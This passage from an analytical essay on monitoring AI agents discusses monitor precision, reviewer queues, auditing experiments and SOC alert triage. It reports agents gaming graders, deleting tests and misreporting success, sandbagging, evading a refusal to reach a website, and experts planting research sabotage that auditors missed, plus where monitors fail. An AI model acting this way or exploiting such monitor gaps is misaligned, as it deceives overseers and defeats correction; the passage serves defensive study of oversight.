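So if the reported ratio comes from the 5% setting, it fits a population in which about one session in 30 contains reward hacking. Evidence from real use suggests a somewhat lower rate. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Misrepresenting success is not quite the same as reward hacking, so the figure is only a rough guide. The last row uses the base rate from the earlier example, which is more realistic for something like password theft.

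METR's reviewers fully checked 2,690 transcripts and found a behaviour of interest in 1,676 of them and none in the other 1,014. A monitor that caught 85% of the transcripts with such behaviour and flagged 5% of those without it would raise about 1,425 true alerts and 51 false ones, a precision of about 97%. But this collection is very different from ordinary traffic. METR says the proportions do not measure how common the behaviours are, since it went looking for them.

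The collection is also too small to test the monitors that companies would need for rare harms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand would flag about one of the 1,014 harmless transcripts, and one that was ten times better would most likely flag none. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed harmless, but METR estimates that about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, are wrong. That is far more than the handful of false alarms an engineer would be trying to count.

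The catch rates are also uncertain. METR has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so one missed case changes the rate by about a percentage point or more. Every auditor caught one easy example, in which OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded it so that every answer would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. METR produced its direct examples of sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and having another model remove mentions of the instruction. METR warns that such examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic.

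Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This seems right, because a company that wants to know whether cheating has doubled since last month can tolerate mistakes if it knows roughly how many to expect, whereas a reviewer looking for one stolen password has to go through all the false alarms.

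### Honest failure that looks like cheating

Agents fail honestly much more often than they cheat, and the results can look alike. In one MALT transcript, an agent had to train a model to 90% accuracy. It stopped before reaching that target, citing computing limits, with about half its token budget unused. Other models and people had completed the task. The agent may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or it may have wrongly believed that it had run out of options. METR thinks such behaviour is worth monitoring but says it can have entirely benign causes.

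Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an experiment to distinguish hacking from failing. An agent had to reconcile four customer orders with delivery records and then submit a report. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could easily cheat the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without finding evidence of delivery.

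An honest agent and a cheating one can see the same score. Suppose each has six orders to process. The honest agent works through all six but gets three wrong, while the other does three properly and deletes the rest from its list. Both see a perfect score, though each has done only half the work. To label such cases, Kezendirane replayed each session, undid the suspicious action at the end and recalculated the score. Restoring the deleted orders halves the cheating agent's score, while the honest agent's score doesn't change because there is nothing to undo.

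The monitors received up to three levels of evidence. The first level contained the task and the agent's final report. The second added the full log of actions and results, and the third added a list of the changes each action had made, such as which required orders the agent had removed. The main test used 60 sessions by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. These sessions included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane left out the other two sessions, in which the agent had tried a different trick.

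The narrow prompt listed two forbidden actions as the only ones the monitor should count. The broad prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor and prompt | Evidence | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, narrow | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 8B, narrow | Log and list of changes | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, broad | Log and list of changes | 4 | 0 |
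| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow | Log and list of changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad | Log | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad | Log and list of changes | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | Log | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt mostly traded missed cheats against false alarms. Gemini, a more capable model, was better at telling cheating from failure. With the fullest evidence, its d′ works out at about 2.3 with the broad prompt, compared with about 1.3 for the small monitor with the narrow prompt. Surprisingly, the list of changes did not help either model much. It doubled the small monitor's false alarms and reduced the number of cheats Gemini caught.

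The samples are small, so these rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini's false-alarm rate in the main test runs from 1% to 15%, so a company with 1,000 honest failures a day could expect between 10 and 150 false alerts. Its catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 84%. The results also all come from one artificial task, and the labels describe what the agent did, so they can't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

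A larger follow-up casts some doubt on the idea that weak monitors react to a resemblance between failure and cheating. Another small agent produced 162 honest failures, 113 honest successes and only 4 attempts to cheat. With the narrow prompt and the fullest evidence, Llama 8B flagged 77 of the failures and 39 of the successes, or 116 false alarms for at most four true ones. Nearly all the failures had scores that understated the agent's real progress, because it had done work and forgotten to mark it complete, so they did not look like inflated scores. The monitor seems to have flagged ordinary work of all kinds, and failed work slightly more often.

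Better monitors can also fail by describing a cheat without flagging it. Kezendirane scripted an agent to raise its share of completed orders by adding easy extra ones to its list, a cheat that neither prompt named. Gemini flagged none of 25 such sessions, even with the broad prompt. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders, which fits what Endsley calls perception, but they did not show comprehension of the orders as cheating.

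Llama 8B, reading the log with the narrow prompt, flagged all 25 dishonest sessions and none of the 25 similar-looking honest ones. But every explanation it gave falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A conscientious reviewer who checked that claim would find that no required orders had been removed, and might well close a true alert.

### A small rise in noise and a long delay

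False alarms take up reviewers' time even when the reviewers recognise every one of them. Suppose a reviewer clears six alerts an hour on average and five arrive. She has a sixth of her time to spare, so it might seem that she would usually get to each alert at once. But alerts arrive at random moments and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue forms. If both vary in the standard random way and she takes alerts in order of arrival, then

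average time from arrival to finished review = 1 / (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

With five alerts arriving an hour, the average delay is 1/(6 − 5), or one hour. With 5.7, it is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 hours. A 14% increase in alerts more than triples the delay and raises the average number of alerts waiting or under review from 5 to 19. Even if the additional alerts are all harmless, a true alert has to wait behind them, because nobody knows it is true until someone reads it.

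In the same model, the reviewer finishes about 39% of alerts within 30 minutes of their arrival when five arrive an hour, and about 14% when 5.7 arrive an hour. Even if she judges every alert correctly, at the higher rate her understanding of what the agents are doing is more than three hours out of date.

These averages are for a queue that runs continuously, where the backlog carries over from one shift to the next. A reviewer who started with an empty queue would take days to reach the higher average. However, real alerts tend to come in clusters, since one misbehaving run can set off many of them, so waits are longer than the formula gives. At six or more arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

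At 5.7 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average time to resolve an alert from 3.3 hours to about 13 minutes, but suitable people may be hard to find. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. A reviewer there has to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

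### Stricter thresholds, second filters and samples

Queueing delay is a good reason to set a stricter threshold. Cutting alerts from 5.7 to 5 an hour eliminates only 12% of the alerts but 70% of the delay. If nearly all the removed alerts are false, the company learns of most true ones sooner and misses very few.

Raising the alert threshold to reduce false alarms misses much more of the subtle misconduct than the blatant kind. For example, an auditor might catch 98% of reward hacking and 80% of sandbagging while flagging 5% of harmless sessions. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions would reduce those catch rates to about 73% and 27%. The auditor would still catch the blatant cases, which somebody might have noticed anyway.

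Misconduct that builds up in small steps is also likely to stay below the threshold. Chetan Arora, a software and security specialist at Monash University, discussed an OpenAI agent that gained access to Australia's Medicare website after another route was refused. He told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that the system should have treated a second attempt after a refusal as a red flag, "not routine background noise". But competent programmers also routinely try another way after an error. Alerts on every retry would overwhelm the reviewer, so the rule would have to distinguish a refusal of permission from an ordinary error.

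A second AI filter can remove false alarms without this loss if it doesn't repeat the first auditor's mistakes. Suppose 2% of 100,000 sessions contain reward hacking, and the first auditor passes on 1,960 true alerts and 4,900 false ones. A second auditor with the same error rates then checks the flagged sessions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, it passes on about 1,920 true alerts and 245 false ones, and precision rises from 29% to 89%. If it makes the same mistakes, it passes on all 6,860 alerts and precision stays at 29%.

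Real pairs of models probably fall between these extremes, and a disagreement between them isn't always a false alarm. In Kezendirane's main test, Gemini caught the four cheats that Llama 8B caught with the same broad prompt, and five more. Requiring both models to agree would have removed Gemini's one false alarm but lost five of its nine catches. Letting either Gemini or the pair of fixed rules raise an alert worked much better, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm among the 35 honest failures, but neither could catch the cheat with the extra orders.

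Many two-stage systems exist mainly to save computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a similar first check that reduced the text an auditing model had to process by more than 80% in two simulated systems. Because the second stage receives only what the first stage flags, the system cannot catch anything the first stage misses.

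The second stage may also produce no review, because the model refuses or the provider's safety filter blocks the request. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label Hall and Thompson's transcripts. In the main tests of *Efficient Auditing*, the model provider's safety filter rejected 15 of the gated audit's 347 requests, and 14 of those involved unsafe runs. The system counted a refusal as a detection, and a refusal was the only basis for 14 of its 59 detections. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution, but the reviewer receives an alert with no account of what the agent did.

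A second filter can sort the queue instead of deleting alerts from it. Suppose 5.7 alerts arrive per hour and the filter moves 0.3 per hour to the front. The reviewer is as busy as before, but those alerts take about 20 minutes on average from arrival to finished review, while the rest take about 3.5 hours instead of 3.3. A true alert that the filter ranks too low is reviewed late, but it still reaches a person. The benefit depends on how well the filter ranks, and *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) warns that the ability it measured in AI auditors to distinguish sabotage would not be good enough where sabotage is rarer.

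An experiment by Anthropic supports keeping a person involved. Its automated auditing agent, working alone, identified one of three saboteur models. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The scores helped the auditor choose what to read but were not useful for determining which models were saboteurs.

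Random sampling is the only one of the three methods that examines sessions the monitor scored as harmless, so it can help estimate how much harm the monitor misses. If a reviewer reads 300 of these sessions at random and correctly finds nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. That is reassuring about common forms of cheating, but it still allows nearly 1,000 harmful sessions in 100,000, so it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare harm. If 10 sessions in 100,000 are harmful, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

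A company can also run the monitor on a sample and correct the count for its known mistakes. If the monitor flags a share p of sessions, the estimated base rate is

b = (p − f) / (m − f),

where m is the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, as before. With m at 98%, f at 5% and 7% of sessions flagged, the estimate is about 2.2%. But if f is really 6%, the true figure is about 1.1%, half as much. The method that Hall and Thompson recommend for measuring prevalence therefore works well for common misconduct and becomes unreliable once the misconduct is rarer than the uncertainty in f.

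Auditing a random sample of an agent's actions might prevent some misconduct as well as measure it. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Market Business News) describes a theoretical model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent they consider. For this to work, the agent must not know in advance which actions the provider will audit, the evidence must survive, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective. Nobody has shown that real agents respond this way.

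A person or model that reads sessions one at a time can also miss some failures. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when someone analyses several transcripts together. The OpenAI agents' message board was partly such a case, since no single transcript could show that hundreds of agents were working together.

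## An experiment with human auditors of AI research transcripts

Companies can't easily measure how often reviewers escalate true alerts, because nobody knows for certain which alerts were true. A team led by Redwood Research avoided this problem by planting the misconduct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, the team gave transcripts to human auditors who had far more time and help than a reviewer working through a queue of alerts. The auditors did not perform significantly better than chance.

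### How the experiment worked

The team chose ten new research questions in AI safety. One human researcher stood in for a future AI agent, because current agents cannot do all such projects alone and do not appear to sabotage research of their own accord. The researcher first tried to answer each question honestly. For nine of the ten, the researcher then started again and tried to reach a different headline conclusion without anyone noticing. Three of these questions got two sabotaged versions each, which made 10 honest transcripts and 12 sabotaged ones. Each transcript contained a final report, the code and results, and a log of file changes and commands. The sabotaged transcripts held 33 planted flaws, of which 17 were major, meaning the headline result depended on them.

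The 25 auditors had varying experience of machine learning and AI safety. Together they completed 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged transcripts and 49 of honest ones. Fifteen of the auditors answered a questionnaire about their background, and their answers showed no clear relationship with how well they did, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

The organisers told auditors that each transcript had a 50% chance of containing sabotage, which they defined as any deliberate action that led to a wrong headline answer. Messy code, corrected mistakes and small errors that left the conclusion standing did not count. Auditors had 90 minutes of active work per transcript, and the clock stopped while programs ran or while they wrote up their findings. They received two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, could use any AI agent released by June 1, 2026, and could rerun the code or try new experiments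 with no limit on computing. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes they stated the probability of sabotage and made five specific guesses about its cause, each with a proposed fix. Once they had submitted the final report, they learned the truth, so they could use it in their next audit. (The first 11 audits followed an earlier procedure with only one AI audit. Leaving them out hardly changes the results.)

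### Accuracy after 90 minutes

The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged transcript gave a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have had no skill or moderate skill. Their median probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged transcripts and 40% for honest ones. The squared error of their probabilities was slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

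If a stated probability of 50% or more counts as an accusation, the auditors missed 25 of the 55 sabotaged cases (45%) and falsely accused 17 of the 49 honest ones (35%). Their d′ was about 0.5, compared with 3.6 for the hypothetical monitor in the first section. With a threshold of 30%, they would have caught 45 of the 55 sabotaged cases but falsely accused 36 of the 49 honest ones.

Auditors had even more trouble saying what was wrong. They had 155 chances to identify a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every auditor who could have found it. They identified the flaw precisely enough for the fix to work in 27 cases, got it partly right in 14 and missed it in 114 (74%). In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts, the auditor found none of the major flaws. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor.

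Serious sabotage was not noticeably easier to detect. AI models rated how far each sabotaged report's conclusions had moved from those of the honest run, and these ratings barely correlated (0.10) with how suspicious the auditors were.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices, and the team deliberately left these in the honest transcripts. These flaws differ from sabotage in intent, but the log omitted the researcher's private reasoning and conversations with coding assistants, so auditors had to infer intent from the work itself.

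One project tested whether a technique could work, and in the honest run it did. In a sabotaged version, the researcher left out an approach that the assignment allowed, tried a less suitable one at length, and reported no reliable effect. A report like this can mislead even if it describes every experiment accurately. One of the three auditors identified the missing approach exactly, but all three put the chance of sabotage below 50%. The auditor who identified it presumably took the omission for an ordinary choice.

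Auditors also struggled to tell their right guesses from their wrong ones. On sabotaged transcripts, about one guess in four matched a planted flaw. Median confidence was 30% for the guesses that matched and 20% for those that didn't, so anyone given an auditor's five guesses would have had little basis for choosing among them.

A surprising result is weak evidence of sabotage, because honest experiments often surprise experts too. The team asked researchers to predict the results of six of the honest experiments, and only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct.

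A company deciding whether to rely on a result might do better to ask auditors whether the conclusion is right before asking about the model's intent. Wrong conclusions are probably much more common than sabotage, so a smaller share of the alarms would be false, and unintentional errors are worth correcting too. Intent still matters for deciding whether to keep using the model. Dropping the question of intent would not help with the flaws that auditors never noticed.

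### More time and more AI help

It is unclear whether more time improved the auditors' judgement. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 at 30 minutes to 0.56 at 60 and 0.59 at 90, but the 95% interval for the total change runs from −0.13 to 0.24. The number of exact identifications rose from 22 to 27 in the first extra half hour and did not change in the second. Auditors also abandoned right answers. Only 13 of the 22 flaws they had identified exactly at 30 minutes still counted as exact at 90.

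Splitting the time among several auditors looks more promising. Three separate 30-minute audits together scored 39% on the major flaws, with half credit for partial answers, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. However, this scoring assumes that somebody can pick the right guesses out of all three lists, and the auditors' confidence would not have helped with that.

The experiment can't show whether the AI-written audits helped, because every auditor received at least one, leaving no comparison group. The available evidence looks discouraging. On the same scale, a single supplied AI audit scored 28% on the major flaws, slightly more than the people who had read it. The two AI audits together scored 38%, so the auditors were given more correct answers than they submitted. They were likely to leave some out, since two AI audits contained ten guesses and an auditor could submit only five.

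The AI audits may also have narrowed the human auditors' search. In one project, all five auditors identified the same badly chosen setting within 30 minutes, but none found either of the other two major flaws. The saboteur had accidentally exposed that setting late in the project, and the team says this drew the attention of first the AI audits and then the human auditors. This could be automation bias, but the clue was real and the auditors might have found it without the AI audits.

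The team also had nine AI models audit the transcripts alone, without supplied audits, feedback, or the ability to run experiments. The table shows the three that identified the most flaws.

| Auditor | AUROC | Planted flaws identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 0.65 | 27% |

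These models probably identified flaws better than the humans did, but with only ten research questions, the 95% interval for every difference includes zero. Weaker models scored about the same as the humans or lower. The comparison is also partly between older and newer AI, because Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after the June cutoff and the human auditors could not use them. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not exactly identified in any human or AI audit.

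### The same error rates at one in 1,000

Half the transcripts in the experiment were sabotaged, a much larger share than a real queue would contain. The team calculates that if 1% of transcripts were sabotaged, only 1.6% of accusations would be correct. The next table applies the precision formula from the first section to 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 (0.1%) are sabotaged.

| Stated probability that counts as an accusation | Sabotaged transcripts caught (of 100) | Honest transcripts accused | Precision |
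|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82 | about 73,400 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 55 | about 34,700 | 0.16% |
| 54% | 51 | about 30,600 | 0.17% |
| 70% | 22 | about 20,400 | 0.11% |

At the 50% threshold, there are about 635 false accusations for every true one. An accusation raises the chance that a transcript is sabotaged from 0.1% to only 0.16%, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

Auditors who knew that sabotage was this rare would demand stronger evidence, so they would not accuse a third of honest researchers. But the experiment suggests they would seldom find such evidence, since auditors put the probability of sabotage at 90% or higher in only two of the 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts. If an auditor's estimate rises from 50% to 90%, and both numbers are accurate, the evidence is nine times as likely under sabotage as under honesty. The same evidence should raise an estimate of 1 in 1,000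 to only about 0.9%.

None of the 49 honest transcripts received a 90% rating, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate of accusing only at that level could still be as high as about 6%. For half of these accusations to be correct, the rate would have to be around 1 in 27,000. Even then, the threshold would miss 53 of every 55 sabotaged transcripts.

A company would screen transcripts with a monitor before sending them to human auditors, so bad transcripts would be more common in the auditors' queue than this calculation assumes. The best monitors that METR tested caught 80% to 90% of cruder misbehaviour while flagging 5% of harmless transcripts. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts were bad, about 1.7% of those flagged by such a monitor would be bad. If human auditors then judged the flagged transcripts with the error rates from the experiment, only about 2.6% of the ones they flagged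 would be bad, and they would clear 45% of the sabotage that the monitor had caught. This estimate is generous to the monitor because it uses detection rates for cruder misbehaviour. If Astra's scores for sabotaged and harmless transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 24% of the expert sabotage in this experiment at the same false-positive rate.

Ninety minutes per transcript is also unrealistic for most queues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Auditing each for 90 minutes would take 81,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. Most coding tasks are smaller than a research project and would need less time, but an auditor with only a few minutes can't rerun an experiment either.

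Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is the right figure. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage such research. None did so spontaneously, though some continued sabotage that was already under way. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also reports no confirmed sabotage. Because the lack of confirmed cases made an automated grader hard to tune, the institute relied on people to read the transcripts. Its transcripts may have been easier to judge than those in the Redwood experiment, but if its readers were as fallible as the Redwood auditors, the lack of confirmed sabotage is only modest evidence that none occurred.

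Milder misconduct may be more common. The Redwood team cites an OpenAI report that its models had withheld help on internal safety research without disclosing it. Astra also completed fewer coding tasks that OpenAI framed as safety research than matching tasks with a different framing.

The researcher who played the saboteur was in some ways harder to catch than a present-day agent would be. This person was an expert, had unlimited time to think and had already seen the honest result. The log also contained none of the written reasoning that gives many current agents away. All 12 sabotaged transcripts came from this one researcher, so the error rates could be quite different for another saboteur.

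In another respect, the saboteur had a harder task than a real one, because the rules required an attack on every question assigned for sabotage. A real saboteur could wait for a project where the attack was easy to hide. Before seeing any audits, the researcher rated how easy most of the attacks would be to detect. No human or AI auditor identified, even partly, any of the planted flaws in the two attacks rated hardest to detect, although the auditors were no less suspicious of those transcripts than of the others.

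## Security operations centres: analysts, alert queues and AI triage

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Target's malware detection software raised alerts while the intruders installed the programs that would send the card data out. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) that Target appeared not to have responded to multiple automated warnings. The company removed the malware in mid-December, after the Justice Department told it about suspicious card activity.

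Target later said that its security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. If so, they perceived the activity without comprehending it, like the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board. People often cite the breach as a case of alert overload. That is plausible, but a missed alert doesn't by itself show that the queue was too long, since someone with only one alert to read can also misjudge it.

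### From alert to closed ticket

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work first-hand, since two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a large university's SOC.

An analyst receives an alert as a ticket, for example when a computer on campus contacts a suspicious outside address. She looks up that address in several services that track addresses used in attacks. Then she searches the SIEM (security information and event management system), the central store of logs, to find which internal address made the contact. Internal addresses pass from one device to another, so she uses a third system to find which device had the address at the time of the contact, and a fourth to find its owner. She can then judge whether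 this was an intrusion. She writes a report, attaches screenshots as evidence, and closes or escalates the ticket.

Each lookup an analyst makes depends on the previous one, so one missing log can leave her unable to finish. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements. In Endsley's terms, most of the effort goes into perception, and an analyst in a hurry may have little time left for comprehension.

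### True alerts with harmless causes

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed staff in security operations centres for *99% False Positives* (2022), which distinguishes two kinds of alert that analysts often lump together as false positives. In a false alert, the rule misidentifies what happened, for example by flagging an ordinary file as malware. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026).

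One rule at the university SOC, for example, fires when a computer uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a machine behind a firewall reachable from the internet. An intruder might set up a tunnel to keep access to a compromised machine, but students also set them up for their own projects, and the alert is accurate in both cases.

An engineer can reduce false alerts by correcting the rule. Changing a rule to suppress benign triggers is risky, because a rule that excludes students' tunnels will probably miss an intruder's too. The analyst needs local information, such as who owns the machine and whether anyone had approved the change. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, describes a new service appearing on ten servers at once. If the company's administrators install software first and tell the security team later,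 neither a person nor an AI can tell their work from an attack.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts also cope with the volume of alerts by suppressing whole classes of them, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows this can avoid notice by triggering only alerts in the suppressed classes. According to the survey, analysts in the Alahmadi study felt a steady stream of false positives made their decisions worse, but the study did not measure this effect.

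Most figures for how many alerts go unread are weak. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security specialists in February 2026 and reported that organisations receive nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leave 63% of them unhandled. Antipov notes that these numbers come from respondents' answers, not system logs. CNews' *Каскад ИИ-моделей MaxPatrol O2 закрывает две трети инцидентов без участия человека* (2026) gives the same 63% without a source, in a report on claims by Positive Technologies, another security vendor, about its own AI triage product.

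The evidence that real attacks are rare is firmer. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, some common measures of accuracy are almost useless, because a program that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time. Positive Technologies says that its product closes 68% of incidents without a person, and supports its accuracy by reporting that more than 98% of its verdicts match those of the company's cloud service. The company's incidents may contain a larger share of attacks than 0.01%, but a buyer would still need to know how many attacks the product closed by mistake.

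### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Employees forward suspicious emails to their security operations centre, and most turn out to be harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether an AI agent sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer, helps analysts sort these emails.

The trial used 167 outside security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails. These came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

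- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, but didn't know that an AI had ordered them.
- The aware group (56) saw the same order as the blind group, with the agent's verdicts and short explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

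The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to plant some. He gave malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. Every analyst's queue contained one of these emails and one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict.

Bono's headline result is an estimate that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the emails the agent flagged, as users of the product do. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails are malicious. If the agent is right 80% of the time and 20% of emails are malicious, the estimate falls to 3.1 times.

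Most of the gain follows from the filtering. If 12% of emails are malicious and a perfect filter removes all the rest, an analyst working at the same speed and accuracy would find more than eight times as many per minute. The measure also ignores whatever the filter wrongly removes. Bono calculates the aware group's rate as

malicious emails found per minute = πa / T,

where π is the agent's precision, a is the share of truly malicious flagged emails that the analyst confirms, and T is the average number of minutes per flagged email. The agent's catch rate does not appear. An agent that hid half of all attacks would get the same productivity score as one that hid none, provided its flagged emails were equally easy to judge.

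The agent's planted mistakes had a much larger effect when it wrongly judged an email "not malicious" than when it wrongly judged one malicious. When it wrongly judged emails malicious, 54% of the aware group agreed, but 48% of the control group also judged those emails malicious without any prompting, so the difference could easily be chance. When it wrongly judged emails "not malicious", the aware group missed 46% of the attacks and the control group missed 17%, which works out at about 26 of 56 analysts against 9 of 52.

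This looks like automation bias, but part of it may have been sensible. On emails that the agent called harmless, the aware group caught 54% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the truly harmless emails, compared with 83% and 35% for the control group. These rates give d′ values of about 1.2 and 1.3, so the two groups were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails. The verdict mostly made the aware group require more evidence before calling an email an attack. They had good reason to do so, because Bono had told them, correctly for this test, that only one "not malicious" verdict in 20 was wrong. A correct "malicious" judgement earned four points and a correct "not malicious" judgement earned one. Given that error rate and scoring, an analyst should call an email with a "not malicious" verdict an attack only if the evidence is at least 4.75 times as likely for an attack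 as for a harmless email.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the aware group, the planted attack always appeared among 19 harmless emails that came after the ones the agent had flagged, while in the control group it could appear anywhere. Results from the blind group could have separated the effects of the order and the verdict, but Bono reports the miss rate on planted emails only for the aware and control groups.

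Practitioners seem more worried that AI will wrongly confirm an attack than that it will wrongly dismiss one. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) quotes Matt Bromiley, an instructor at the training organisation SANS, on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals. He says they are comfortable letting AI prioritise vulnerabilities but "far less comfortable letting it confirm a true positive". In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts checked fairly carefully when the agent called an alert malicious, and were misled when it wrongly called one benign.

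### Hiding the emails that an AI has cleared

Bono concludes that SOCs should hide emails that the agent judges harmless. He argues that reviewing them takes a lot of time and gains little, because analysts are likely to agree with the agent. But analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict overruled it 54% of the time, which they could not do if the email were hidden.

The formula for overall detection shows the resulting loss in detection. Bono says that the agent's catch rate was around 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements. The aware group confirmed 88% of the attacks the agent flagged. The next table combines these rates with the results for the planted emails.

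| What analysts see | Attacks caught | Harmless emails wrongly accused, among those the agent cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All emails, no agent | 79% | 35% |
| Only the emails the agent flags | 70% | none |
| All emails, with the agent's verdicts | about 81% | 14% |
| Flagged emails with verdicts, cleared emails without | about 87% | 35% |

The last row assumes that analysts judge the cleared emails as the control group did, so they must not be able to guess what the missing verdict means. A SOC could prevent them from guessing by mixing the cleared emails with new emails and sending them to other analysts.

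After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that hiding alerts reduced detection by four percentage points. The loss was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real one. If analysts confirm 88% of the attacks the agent flags, the agent would have to flag about 90% of all attacks for hiding alerts to match the 79% that the control group caught without the agent.

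Still, hiding the emails that the agent clears may be the right choice for ordinary phishing, because many SOCs could make better use of the time needed to review them. Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of the attacks with a precision of 80%. It then clears about 8,800 emails, of which about 240 are attacks. Analysts who reviewed all of the cleared emails with the agent's verdicts visible would catch about 130 more attacks, or one for every 68 or so emails read, and would wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless emails.

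A SOC should not hide all of the cleared emails from its analysts, because it would not find out if the agent's catch rate fell from 80% to 60%. Random sampling works better here than it does for rare harm by AI agents. In the example, a random sample of 300 cleared emails would contain about eight attacks, and analysts as good as the control group would find six or seven of them if they read the emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

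The case for hiding cleared alerts from analysts is weaker outside phishing. Microsoft is now testing the same agent on some alerts about user accounts and cloud services. The phishing trial provides no evidence about how often the agent would wrongly clear these alerts, and a missed takeover of an administrator's account could do much more harm than a missed phishing email.

### Where an AI companion and analysts disagreed

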